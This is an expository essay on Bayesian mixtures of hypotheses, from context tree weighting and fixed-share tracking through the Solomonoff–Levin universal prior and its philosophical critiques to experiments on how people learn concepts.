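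In *Bayesian context trees*, Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues (2022) extend the method to alphabets of m symbols and to a coin that stops with any chosen probability β. A tree's weight is then β raised to the number of places where it stops before depth D, multiplied by 1 − β raised to the number of places where it branches. They recommend β = 1 − 2^(1−m), which is 1/2 for two symbols and 7/8 for the four letters of DNA. They applied the method to a recording of nerve impulses with about four million samples, allowing memories of up to 1,500 symbols. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, the number of models of that depth has more than 10^450 digits.

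### Predictors that take turns

An ordinary mixture can recover too slowly when the best hypothesis changes. Suppose for 50 days forecaster A gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever weather occurs and forecaster B gives it 0.1, and then they swap. By day 50 the odds in favour of A are 9^50 to 1, so the mixture takes another 50 days to return to even odds.

The remedy is to treat each sequence of forecasters, one per round, as a separate hypothesis. With ten forecasters (usually called "experts", a term for any source of predictions) and 100 rounds, there are 10^100 sequences. The fixed-share method, which Herbster and Warmuth (1998) introduced in *Tracking the Best Expert*, stores only ten weights.

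The prior on sequences is again a short random procedure. The first expert is equally likely to be any of the N experts. Before each later round, the sequence keeps its current expert with probability 1 − α, and otherwise draws one at random from all N, which may be the same one again. Each round then requires two steps, which *Lecture 10 Scribe Notes* (2015) sets out for general losses. For log loss, the first step multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to what happened:

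v(i) = w(i) × Pᵢ(x)

The second moves a fraction α of every weight into a common pool and divides the pool equally:

new w(i) = (1 − α) v(i) + α V/N

where V is the sum of all the v(i). The next prediction is the average of the experts' predictions with these new weights.

Ten numbers are enough because all the sequences that have the same expert in the current round can share a single weight, equal to their combined total. For example, the sequences that have expert 3 in the current round have different histories, but the prior gives them the same chances of switching from now on, because those chances depend only on the current expert. Expert 3 will also make the same next prediction in all of them. By round 100, each of the ten weights is a sum over 10^99 sequences.

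In the example with two forecasters, setting α to 0.02 keeps B's share of the weight at or above 1%, and that share rises above half two days after the swap.

The bound on the loss comes from the same argument as for an ordinary mixture. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, state it as a regret of at most minus the logarithm of the sequence's prior weight. For a sequence with k switches over T rounds, this is

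log N + k log(N/α) + (T − 1 − k) log(1/(1 − α + α/N))

With ten experts, 100 rounds, three switches and α = 0.03, the limit on the extra loss is about 32 bits relative to the best choice, made in hindsight, of three switching times and four experts. Giving all 10^100 sequences the same weight corresponds to α = 1 and has a limit of 332 bits. The method then resets its weights to equality after every round, so it never learns. At the other extreme, α = 0 gives the ordinary mixture. Herbster and Warmuth show that if α suits the number of switches, the extra loss is of the order of k log N + k log(T/k).

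A weakness of the method is that α must be chosen in advance. With α = 0.5, the limit for the same three switches rises to 99 bits, and Koolen and de Rooij note that the penalty for a bad choice grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* shows how to learn α from the data. This adds the same loss as learning the bias of a coin, which is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits over n tosses with the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate. Learning α also takes more memory, because the number of stored weights now grows with the number of rounds as well as the number of experts.

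### When exact summing fails

Both methods require the prior and the likelihood to split into factors that many hypotheses share. In context tree weighting, each toss contributes one factor to a model's weight, and each context contributes one factor to the probability of the data. The factor E(00) is the same in every model that includes the context 00. A tree of depth 10 has only 2,047 such factors, and the probability that any of the 10^181 models assigns to the data is a product of some of them. Fixed-share has one factor for each possible step from one expert to the next and one for each expert's prediction in each round. Koolen and de Rooij draw priors of this kind as graphs, with arrows for the possible steps, and the running time is proportional to the number of arrows.

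The factors that predict within a context can be complicated. *Context-tree weighting for real-valued time series* (Papageorgiou and Kontoyiannis, 2021) attaches a separate forecasting formula to each context and uses the same recursion for economic and financial data. But small changes to the prior can violate the condition. If an expert can never return once dropped, the future depends on which experts the sequence has already used as well as the current one. The recursion then needs one weight for each combination of current expert and set of used experts, which means 5,120 weights instead of ten for ten experts, and about 16 billion for 30 experts.

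A similar problem arises if contexts on different branches of a tree can share a probability. If 00 and 11 share one, for example, the estimate needs their combined counts, so the computer can't finish the sum for either branch separately. Kontoyiannis and colleagues discuss models that group contexts freely in this way, and remark that the lack of structure makes good ones hard to find.

For formulas from a grammar, the prior factorises but the likelihood causes trouble. The weight of "F and G" is the product of 1/4 and the weights of F and G. Whether "F and G" fits the data, however, depends on whether F and G are true of the same objects, so it isn't enough to know how well each fits by itself. One can still sum exactly by grouping formulas that describe the same concept. For the grammar with three features, let p(t) be the total weight of the formulas that describe concept t. Then

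p(t) = 1/6 if t is a single feature (otherwise 0) + ¼ p(not t) + ¼ Σ p(u) p(v)

where the sum runs over all pairs of concepts u and v whose overlap is t. There are 256 concepts, so this is a system of 256 equations, which a computer can solve by repeated substitution. With the seven features of the mushrooms, there would be 2^128 equations.

General programs allow even less reuse. A program can use any of its instructions to produce any part of its output, and changing one bit can alter everything it prints, so two programs that share their first thousand bits may have no output in common. How well one of them predicts is therefore not a reliable guide to how well the other does, and there is no small set of factors from which to build the sum.

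### Sampling and search

Random sampling can replace the exact sum. The computer moves at random from hypothesis to hypothesis, following rules that make it spend time on each in proportion to its posterior weight. It then averages the predictions of the hypotheses it has visited. The rules use only the ratio between two hypotheses' posterior weights, so the total over all hypotheses, which is hard to compute, cancels.

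For formulas, a simple version picks a part of the current formula at random and replaces it with a new part from the grammar. It accepts the result with probability r, or always if r is above 1, where

r = (likelihood of new / likelihood of old) × (number of parts in old / number of parts in new)

The prior does not appear in r because the grammar already proposes formulas in proportion to their weights. For example, after seven random examples that satisfy both "x1" and "x1 and not x2", the posterior odds of the first to the second are 96 to 128. "x1" has one part and "x1 and not x2" has four, counting the whole formula as a part. From "x1", the computer proposes the longer formula with probability 1/576 and always accepts it, since r = 128 × 1/4 = 32. In the other direction, it selects the whole formula with probability 1/4, generates "x1" with probability 1/6 and accepts with probability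 1/32, so it makes this move with probability 1/768. In the long run, it therefore spends 768 steps on the longer formula for every 576 on the shorter one, which matches the posterior odds of 128 to 96.

The sample can be badly wrong in the short run. Moving from "x1" to this one rival takes 576 attempts on average, although the rival has only six symbols, counting each feature as one symbol and including brackets around "not x2". A formula that needs several specific additions, none of which improves the fit until all are in place, may take impractically long to find. The mixture's bound no longer helps, because a hypothesis the sampler hasn't visited effectively has a weight of 0.

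It is also hard to tell when a sampler has run for long enough. Kontoyiannis and colleagues use sampling to explore the posterior over trees, with moves that add or remove one set of branches. They check the sampler by comparing the fraction of time it spends on a tree with the tree's exact posterior probability, which the recursion supplies for any tree. For formulas or programs there is usually no exact value to compare with. The sampler can also get stuck near one good tree when another is many steps away. Kontoyiannis and colleagues therefore add jumps between the most probable trees, which they can find because the trees factorise.

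The other substitute is to search for the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight and predict with that alone. For context trees, Kontoyiannis and colleagues replace the sum in the recursion with the larger of its two terms and obtain the most probable tree exactly. A variant finds the k most probable trees, but the computation it needs can grow like k^m for an alphabet of m symbols. Without such a recursion, a search usually has to try small changes and keep the improvements, so it can stop at a hypothesis that no small change improves even though a much better one exists.

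Even when a search finds the best model, stating that model and encoding the data with it can take more bits than using the mixture. In the example with D = 1, stating the better model takes 1 bit and encoding the four symbols with it takes 2.83 bits, for a total of 3.83 bits, ignoring rounding. The mixture encodes them in 3.61 bits without stating a model. Willems and colleagues point out that the mixture never takes more bits than choosing the best model and stating it.

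The search can also return the wrong concept because it ignores equivalent formulas. After six random examples, it picks "x1", even though those formulas have by then given the narrower concept, "x1 and not x2", more total weight.

The difference between averaging over hypotheses and using only the best one depends on how widely the posterior is spread. Papageorgiou and Kontoyiannis generated a series from a known three-context tree and computed the posterior over trees as the data accumulated. After 100 observations, a tree with no branches had 99.9% of the weight. After 300, the true tree had 57%, and after 500 it had 99.9%. Predicting with the best tree alone is nearly the same as averaging at 100 and 500 observations, but at 300 it ignores 43% of the weight. In their forecasting tests, they used only the most probable tree at each step, and this still gave lower errors than the rival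 methods on simulated series. They did not compare it with the full average over trees, so the tests don't show how much averaging would have helped.

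## A universal weighting rule and its limits

A mixture can learn only the patterns that its hypotheses describe. A context-tree mixture would presumably predict the binary digits of π no better than chance, although a short program can print them. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture that would cover every pattern a computer can produce. Its hypotheses are computer programs, and shorter programs have more weight. Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous around 1970.

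### Feeding random bits to a computer

The construction uses a machine that reads one stream of bits, writes another, and cannot erase what it has written. The input bits come from coin tosses. Suppose first that the machine has only three modes. If the first bit is 0, it copies the rest of its input to its output. If the first two bits are 10, it writes zeros forever, and if they are 11, it writes 0101… forever.

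The output can start with ten zeros in two ways. The input can begin with 10, which has a probability of 1/4, or with a 0 followed by ten more zeros, which has a probability of 1/2048. The total is 513/2048. The output can start with ten zeros and then a 1 only if the input begins with a 0 followed by those eleven bits, which has a probability of 1/4096. So after ten zeros, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is 1/1026. A ten-bit string that only the copying mode can produce, such as 0110100110, has a probability of 1/2048.

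In general, the probability that the output starts with the string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits, and the sum runs over all programs for x. A program for x is any input that makes the machine write x, perhaps with more bits after it, and that has no unnecessary bits at its end. No such program is the beginning of another, so they form a prefix code and the sum is at most 1.

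M is the Solomonoff–Levin prior if the machine is universal. A universal machine reads a codeword for any other machine and then processes the rest of its input as that machine would. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, a universal machine can carry out every possible algorithm.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the complexity of a million coin tosses is almost certainly close to a million bits. No algorithm can compute the complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. That short program would output the string, which contradicts the string's high complexity.

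### What the prior promises

The machine with three modes amounts to a mixture of three hypotheses. It gives a weight of 1/2 to "the bits are coin tosses" and 1/4 each to "zeros for ever" and "0101… for ever". A universal machine similarly amounts to a mixture of all machines. If machine i has a codeword of Lᵢ bits, coin tosses select it with probability 2^−Lᵢ, so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−Lᵢ) Pᵢ(x)

where Pᵢ(x) is the probability that machine i writes x when coin tosses supply its input. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2013 that the converse also holds. Any mixture of these hypotheses with computable positive weights is the Solomonoff–Levin prior of some universal machine.

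It follows that M(x) is at least 2^(−Lᵢ) Pᵢ(x) for every string x and every machine i. This property is called dominance, and it explains why M predicts well. For example, one machine writes the binary digits of π and nothing else. If its codeword has 100 bits, M assigns a probability of at least 2^−100 to the first n digits of π, for every n. That probability is the product of the probabilities M assigns to the successive digits, and 6,900 factors below 0.99 would make the product smaller than 2^−100. So M assigns a probability below 0.99 to fewer than 6,900 digits of π, and at least 0.99 to all the others.

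Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for sources, which are processes that generate bits with given probabilities. A source is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any accuracy. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, states the theorem as a limit on the total expected error. If a computable source has a weight of 2^−100 in the mixture, M's total expected log loss is at most 100 bits more than that of someone who knows the source, no matter how many predictions they make. M's predictions therefore converge to the source's probabilities with probability 1.

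Nobody knows whether the sources in nature are computable, and the statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature need not share the limitations of statisticians. The regret bound for mixtures applies even if the sources are not computable, so on any sequence M loses at most a constant more than any given computable predictor.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a formal logic. Putnam concluded that no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence.

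For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence of bits on which it never does better than coin tossing. Each bit of the sequence depends on the probability the predictor gives to a 1, given the bits so far. If that probability is 1/2 or more, the next bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The predictor therefore gives every bit in the sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit per prediction. The sequence is computable because this procedure is a program for generating it.

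The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate is a simple case. It starts by giving a 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first bit is 0. Its next estimate is 1/4, so the second bit is 1. The next two estimates are 1/2 and 3/8, so the next two bits are 0 and 1. The sequence that defeats it is 0101…, which most people would predict easily. A context-tree mixture soon learns 0101…, but the mixture is also computable, so some other sequence defeats it. Adding that sequence to the mixture as a hypothesis produces a new predictor, which a further sequence defeats.

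Since the Solomonoff–Levin predictor succeeds on all computable sequences, it cannot be computable. Levin's version keeps as much computability as possible. No program can list only the machines that write forever, but a program can list all machines, including those that stop writing. The Solomonoff–Levin prior mixes all of them, and since a machine may write nothing more, the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can sum to less than 1.

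A computer can approximate M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever it finds a program p for x. The total never exceeds M(x) and comes arbitrarily close to it, but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is. M therefore belongs to the class of priors it dominates, which are those a computer can approximate from below. This seems to escape Putnam's argument, but only by relying on a weaker notion of computability.

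### Why the predictions cannot be approximated from below

Approximating from below fails for predictions because a prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of both parts rise as the computer finds more programs, so the estimated ratio can go up or down. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that no other method can approximate the predictions from below either, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof in *Solomonoff Induction*.

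Suppose some method could produce estimates of each prediction that only rise towards the true value. We run it on longer and longer strings of ones until an estimate for "the next bit is 1" exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because the sequence of ones is computable and the predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. We then write a 0, continue with ones until an estimate again exceeds 1/2, write another 0, and so on. Every search ends, so the whole sequence is computable. The estimates never exceed the true predictions, so the true predictions for 1 were also above 1/2 each time a 0 came. The predictor is therefore wrong infinitely often on a computable sequence, which contradicts its success on all of them.

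The only remaining method gives estimates that eventually converge but can get worse at any step, so an estimate of 0.6 might later fall to 0.1. Anyone making a prediction must stop at some estimate. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can decide, nobody could follow the method. Weakening the notion of computability further does not help, because a similar diagonal argument works at each weaker level.

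If computability must be given up anyway, Sterkenburg sees little reason to prefer Levin's version to a plain mixture of all computable sources, which Solomonoff also described in 1964. That mixture also converges on every computable source, and its probabilities for 0 and 1 sum to 1. A related conflict arises in logic. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study probabilities for sentences in a language that includes arithmetic. These probabilities remain uncomputable even under the most natural weakening of the usual requirements.

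### Green, grue and the choice of machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where K_U(x) and K_V(x) are the complexities of x on the two machines. The proof is short. Machine U can run any program for V if the program comes with an interpreter, which is a fixed piece of code that makes U behave like V. The interpreter adds the same number of bits to every program, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters. If c is 1,000, then for a string of a million bits the two complexities differ by at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol.

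The theorem's constant depends on the two machines and holds for all strings. But someone who picks the string first can then choose a second machine that makes the difference in complexity as large as they like. Suppose x has a complexity of a million bits on U. Let V print x if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise run U on the rest of the input. V is universal, and x has a complexity of one bit on V. The constant for U and V is therefore enormous, but the theorem doesn't limit its size.

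*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) connects this to a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the next one will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. A natural reply is that "all emeralds are green" is the simpler hypothesis.

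Suppose we have seen ten green emeralds, and we record green as 0 and blue as 1. The green hypothesis is then "zeros for ever", and the grue hypothesis is "ten zeros, then ones for ever". Suppose the shortest programs for these on machine U have 20 and 40 bits. Counting only these two programs, the odds are 2^20 (about a million) to 1 in favour of green. Now suppose machine V runs U but flips every output bit after the tenth. V is also universal, because a program that makes U write the flipped version of a sequence makes V write the sequence itself. On V, the 20-bit program produces the grue sequence and the 40-bit program produces the green one, so the odds are about a million to 1 in favour of grue.

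An eleventh green emerald would refute this version of grue, but we could then choose a machine that flips the bits after the eleventh. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves more generally that, for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, we can choose a language that puts the hypotheses in any order of simplicity. The number ten in V's definition does not make V more artificial than U, because someone who started with V would define U as the machine that flips V's output after the tenth bit.

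Defenders of the universal prior respond that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. The priors of any two universal machines dominate each other, so if the source is computable, both sets of predictions converge to its true probabilities. This is correct, but it does not cover every sequence. Sterkenburg wrote in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that any two such priors become equivalent in the long run. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) withdraws that claim and proves that for every universal machine there are another machine and a sequence on which their predictions never converge. That sequence cannot be computable, since both predictors succeed on every computable sequence. A bigger weakness of the response is that it concerns only the long run, so it gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green, whether we have seen ten green ones or ten thousand.

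Attempts to find a natural machine have not succeeded. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to average over machines by letting them emulate one another at random and asking how often each would come up in the long run. The process never settles to fixed frequencies, and he concluded that no similar approach would remove the dependence on the choice of machine either. Solomonoff long regarded this dependence as a serious flaw, but later came to see the choice of machine as the place where a reasoner's prior information enters. *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction*, a forum post, gives an everyday version of this view by comparing people's concepts to a programming language shaped by their experience. A cook, for example, has a ready way to distinguish a boning knife from a filleting knife, and most other people do not. Putting prior information into the choice of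 machine is sensible, but it gives up the claim that one prior suits everybody.

### Whether simplicity does the work

Some advocates have taken Solomonoff's theorem as a proof of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. The Solomonoff–Levin predictors favour data with short programs and converge to the truth on any computable source, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth.

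Sterkenburg objected in 2016 that this argument is circular. The equivalence that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved lets one describe the same predictors without mentioning program length, as mixtures that give positive weight to every source a computer can approximate from below. Any mixture converges to the truth if the true source is among its hypotheses. So the theorem relies on the assumption about computability, and shows only that predictors built on that assumption do well when it is true.

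Sterkenburg added in 2026 that shorter programs need not have more weight. Suppose a biased coin supplies the bits of a program, with a probability of 0.9 for a 1. A program of twenty ones then has a probability of 0.12, while a program of two zeros has a probability of 0.01. Yet with a computable bias, and setting aside some technical conditions on the machines, the biased coin leads to exactly the same class of priors as the fair one. All of these priors dominate every computable source, which is the property that the proof of convergence uses.

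This seems right about convergence, but the weights still affect how much a predictor loses before it converges. If the true source has a weight of 2^−1,000,000, the upper limit on that loss is a million bits, which may be too much to make up in a lifetime. A preference for short programs is therefore valuable if the true source has a short program on the chosen machine, but Solomonoff's theorem does not show that it has one.

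### Neth's dilemma

Defenders answer the problem of language dependence by saying that different priors converge, and the problem of uncomputability by saying that computers can approximate the prior. Neth argues that they cannot rely on both answers, because two computable approximations need not converge.

For example, suppose predictor A treats every bit as a fair coin toss, while predictor B gives half its weight to fair coin tosses and half to "zeros for ever". After 20 zeros in a row, B's odds for "zeros for ever" are about a million to one, and its probability that the next ten bits will be zeros is almost 1. A's probability is still 1/1024. More zeros never reduce this difference, because A gives the infinite sequence of zeros a probability of 0, and no data can raise a probability of 0.

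Putnam's argument implies that every computable predictor has such a blind spot, since it must assign probability 0 to the sequence that defeats it. That sequence is 0000… for A and 1000… for B. Two approximations with different blind spots may disagree forever. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that makes this more precise. If one prior assigns positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also assign positive probability to the two ending in maximal disagreement.

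Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to the Solomonoff–Levin prior for a suitable universal machine. This includes A and B, though they hardly look like approximations to it. If the approximation runs programs only up to some limit, one can choose a universal machine that emulates only that predictor within the limit.

One could accept only approximations that rule out the same things. Neth replies that they would all rule out some computable sequence in advance, whereas the prior was meant to detect any computable pattern. A referee suggested instead that a reasoner's real probabilities are those of the uncomputable prior, and the approximations are only tools for calculating them. Neth doubts that a physical reasoner can have uncomputable probabilities, since whatever it represents and acts on is presumably computable.

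The dilemma is a strong objection to the claim that the prior assumes nothing beyond computability and is also useful in practice. It is less of a problem for someone who admits to further assumptions. Two approximations that both give positive weight to the true source will still converge on it. Neth also grants that people who regard every prior as partly subjective face no new problem.

### The prior as a standard to approximate

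Solomonoff knew that his prior was uncomputable but still called it a kind of "gold standard" for inductive systems. On this view, the prior is like the ideal of perfectly consistent beliefs, which no person can meet but which shows how to improve. Hutter, in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (2006), calls the prior an essentially unique solution to the prediction problem and lists its advantages over more familiar priors. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), defend it at length and consider whether some universal machines are more natural than others, without reaching a firm answer.

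Hutter lists the ability to confirm general laws as one advantage of the Solomonoff–Levin prior. Suppose someone gives equal weight to every possible proportion of black ravens, and then sees 1,000 ravens, all black. The probability that the next one is black is now 1001/1002, but the probability that the next thousand all are is only about 1/2, and the probability that every raven in an endless series is black remains 0 however many black ravens they see. But "All ravens are black" has a short program, so the Solomonoff–Levin prior gives it a positive weight, which grows as black ravens appear. Someone could add this one law to an ordinary prior by hand, but the Solomonoff–Levin prior includes every computable law from the start.

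One can approximate the prior by limiting how long each program may run. Neth describes a version that spends a fixed time searching for the shortest program that outputs a string, then uses the shortest one found. As the time limit grows, the length of that program approaches the string's Kolmogorov complexity. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a working approximation that replaces the mixture of all programs with context tree weighting.

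Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, roughly halves a program's weight each time its running time doubles, and has no fixed time limit. The effect on the regret bound depends on how the running time grows. If a program needs a million steps to write its first 1,000 bits, its running time adds about 20 bits to the bound, which is negligible over 1,000 predictions. If a program takes twice as long for each further bit, its running time adds a whole bit to the bound for each prediction, so the bound guarantees nothing better than coin tossing.

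The speed prior is computable, so Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence that the prior fails to predict. By the same bound, the running time of any program for that sequence must roughly double with each further bit, so the prior fails only on patterns that are extremely slow to compute. Using it means assuming that the world does not follow such patterns. This assumption goes beyond computability, as Neth's argument requires, but it is fairly mild and easy to state. The prior still depends on the choice of machine.

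Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal gives useful advice. It does not specify which machine's prior to approximate or which approximation will do well in the time available, and every approximation lacks the guaranteed success on all computable sequences that made the prior attractive. In his view, little remains beyond the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks researchers would do better to ask what inductive bias a given method has and which problems it suits, and he extends this to neural networks. Mingard and colleagues see a "qualitative similarity" between neural networks and Solomonoff's method, but note that networks are computable and so cannot reproduce the prior itself.

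## Tests of whether people use such rules

Nobody can compute the Solomonoff–Levin prior, so people cannot reason with it exactly. They might still follow a simpler rule, such as a grammar that gives short formulas more weight. Psychologists test this by teaching people artificial concepts and comparing their answers with those of a Bayesian model that uses the rule.

If people weight hypotheses in this way, they should generalise by degrees from a few examples, because several hypotheses still have substantial weight. Concepts with longer descriptions should be harder to learn. People should also make sensible guesses about concepts new to them, since the rule covers those too. However, people would also generalise by degrees if they stored the examples and judged new cases by their similarity to them. Most theories of concept learning were of this kind when *The Simplicity Principle in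 Human Concept Learning* reviewed the evidence.

### Generalising from a few examples

*Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2007) summarises a number game that Joshua Tenenbaum devised for his doctoral thesis. People see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that fit a hidden concept, and judge which other numbers fit it. After seeing only 16, they are unsure. The number 17 can seem likely because it is close to 16, and 32 because it is also a power of two. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they expect the other powers of two and little else. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they expect numbers in the same range.

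Tenenbaum's model reproduces this change with 5,090 hypotheses. Forty are mathematical, such as "even numbers", and the other 5,050 are ranges, such as "16 to 23". Murphy gives a slightly simplified version in which the mathematical hypotheses share two-thirds of the weight equally and the ranges share the remaining third equally. Each mathematical hypothesis therefore starts with a weight of 1/60, and each range with 1/15,150. This is the method of dividing a theory's weight among its special cases.

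The four examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 4,800 to 1, because the range contains six powers of two and 50 even numbers. By the same reasoning, they favour "powers of two except 32" over "powers of two" by about 2 to 1. People still expect 32 to belong, so they must have given "powers of two except 32" a much lower prior weight. However, Tenenbaum derived the list of hypotheses from people's judgements of how similar numbers are, and set the two-thirds by hand. The model's fit is therefore better evidence that people average over hypotheses than that they use this particular prior.

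Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, measured how more examples changed people's guesses. Six people saw dots on a screen, each representing a healthy combination of cholesterol and insulin levels. They were told the dots came at random from a rectangle, and had to guess the rectangle. Each person did this 216 times, with 2 to 50 dots spread over different distances.

On one dimension, suppose that n examples span a distance r, and that the prior favours no particular scale. The probability that the concept extends at least a distance d beyond the examples on one side is then

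(r / (r + d))^(n − 1)

This probability falls to one half at d = r for two examples, at 0.41r for three and at 0.15r for six. People's guesses followed the same pattern, with a wider margin when the dots were more spread out and a narrower one when there were more dots. A learner who always chose the smallest rectangle would leave no margin, and one who ignored the size principle would leave the same margin every time. The prior that fit best assumed a typical rectangle size and had one adjustable parameter. The experiment does not test whether people prefer short descriptions, because every rectangle takes four numbers to describe.

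### Difficulty and description length

In 1961 Roger Shepard and colleagues studied concepts that divide eight objects with three yes/no features into two groups of four. There are six types of such concept, if concepts that differ only by swapping features or their values count as the same type. People find the first type easiest, then the second. The next three are about equally hard, and the sixth is the hardest.

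Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that the difficulty comes from description length. The Boolean complexity of a concept is the number of times features appear in its shortest formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not". "Red and large, or red and small" shortens to "red", so its complexity is 1. "Red and large, or neither red nor large" has no shorter equivalent, so its complexity is 4. For the six types, Feldman gives complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match their order of difficulty.

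The match is less exact than it appears from these figures. Finding the shortest formula is computationally hard, and Feldman's approximate method missed some of the shortest ones. Goodman and colleagues give a formula with only four mentions for the third type: "features 1 and 3 are both 0, or feature 2 is 0 and feature 3 is 1". The fourth type is "at least two features are 0", which takes five mentions. The second and third types therefore have equal complexity, although people reliably find the third harder.

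Feldman then tested 41 types of concept with three or four features, using between 20 and 57 people for each of six families of concepts. Participants saw drawings of amoebas for 10 to 20 seconds, divided into examples and non-examples of a species, and then sorted the same amoebas from memory. They made more mistakes on concepts with higher complexity. They also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the examples. Complexity cannot explain this difference, because it stays the same when the two labels are swapped.

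Complexity and this labelling effect together accounted for half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.50). Within single families, after averaging over the two labellings, R² for complexity alone ranged from 0.37 to 0.98. The highest values are weaker evidence than they look, because two of the families contain only three types, and three points often lie close to a straight line.

In this experiment, people saw the correct label of every amoeba before the test, so they had nothing to infer about unseen cases. The results show that people remember concepts with short descriptions more easily, which is weaker evidence than showing that they expect such concepts to be true. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, asked how far the finding extends beyond concepts of this kind. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, reported that description length also accounts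 well for how people learn categories that vary along two dimensions, including very irregular ones.

### A grammar tested on randomly chosen examples

Goodman and colleagues' grammar gives each formula a weight, and their model divides that weight by a fixed factor for every example the formula gets wrong. A short formula that fits most of the examples can therefore end up with more weight than a long one that fits them all.

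The first tests applied the model to earlier experiments. In one, people learned to sort nine objects with four features into two categories, A and B, and then classified all 16 possible objects. The object 0000 was not among the nine, yet people put it in A 82% of the time, more often than most of the A objects they had studied. In the model, the formulas with the most weight, such as "feature 1 is 0" and "feature 3 is 0", classify 0000 the same way but differ on many other objects, so averaging over them makes some objects seem more typical than others. Psychologists had taken such results as evidence that people compare objects with a typical member instead of using rules, but averaging over definite rules can also produce them.

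The model's R² for this experiment was 0.98, with one adjustable parameter. A model that stores examples reached 0.96, and RULEX, which searches for a simple rule and then adds exceptions, reached 0.98. These two models each have at least four adjustable parameters.

Dozens of studies had used this set of nine objects, and some models may happen to suit it, so Goodman and colleagues ran a new experiment with randomly chosen examples. The objects were amoebas with seven yes/no features, so there were 128 kinds, as with the mushrooms. Forty-seven students saw three to six examples of a species and two non-examples for up to 30 seconds, then classified all 128 kinds without feedback. Most students did this for several species, which gave 140 sets of answers.

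With its settings fixed in advance, the model predicted the answers with an average log loss of 0.61 bits per answer, compared with 1 bit for guessing. This makes a typical set of 128 answers about 10^15 times as probable under the model as under guessing. (The paper's figure of 34 orders of magnitude is in powers of e, not powers of ten.) The model did better than guessing on 85% of the sets.

These results are good evidence that people have usable expectations about concepts they have never seen before. They are weaker evidence about how quickly weights fall as rules get longer, because most students seem to have used rules with only one or two features. Some did not choose the best short rule. One student's answers matched "feature 5 is 0" 97% of the time, although that rule got one of the five examples wrong and "feature 1 is 1" fitted all five.

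### Comparing mental languages

Which concepts count as simple depends on the language, as the grue puzzle shows. *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) uses this dependence to study people's mental language experimentally. With only "and", "or" and "not", the concept "red or square, but not both" requires four mentions of a feature, while "red or square" requires two. If people's mental language also had a single word for "one or the other but not both", the two concepts would be equally short. How difficult people find one concept relative to the other is therefore evidence about which words their mental language contains.

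Researchers taught 108 concepts to 1,596 people online. Participants had to work out the meaning of an alien word, "wudsy". They saw 25 sets of one to five objects, which varied in shape, colour and size, and said which objects in each set were wudsy. After each set they saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen as they moved on to the next. Unlike Feldman's task, this one required a guess about new cases at every step.

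Each concept came with two sequences of sets. Piantadosi and colleagues fitted the models to people's answers on one sequence and tested them on the other, so a model with more adjustable numbers had no automatic advantage. The table gives some results for concepts that need only logical words such as "and" and "not".

| What the model assumes | Total log loss on the new sequences | R² for individual answers | R² for the difficulty of concepts |
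|---|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | 16,297 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Lists of conditions joined by "or", as in Goodman and colleagues' grammar | 16,344 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| "And", "or", "not" | 16,427 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Only "not both" | 16,816 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| The first language, with no preference for short formulas | 19,122 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Similarity to stored examples | 23,634 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

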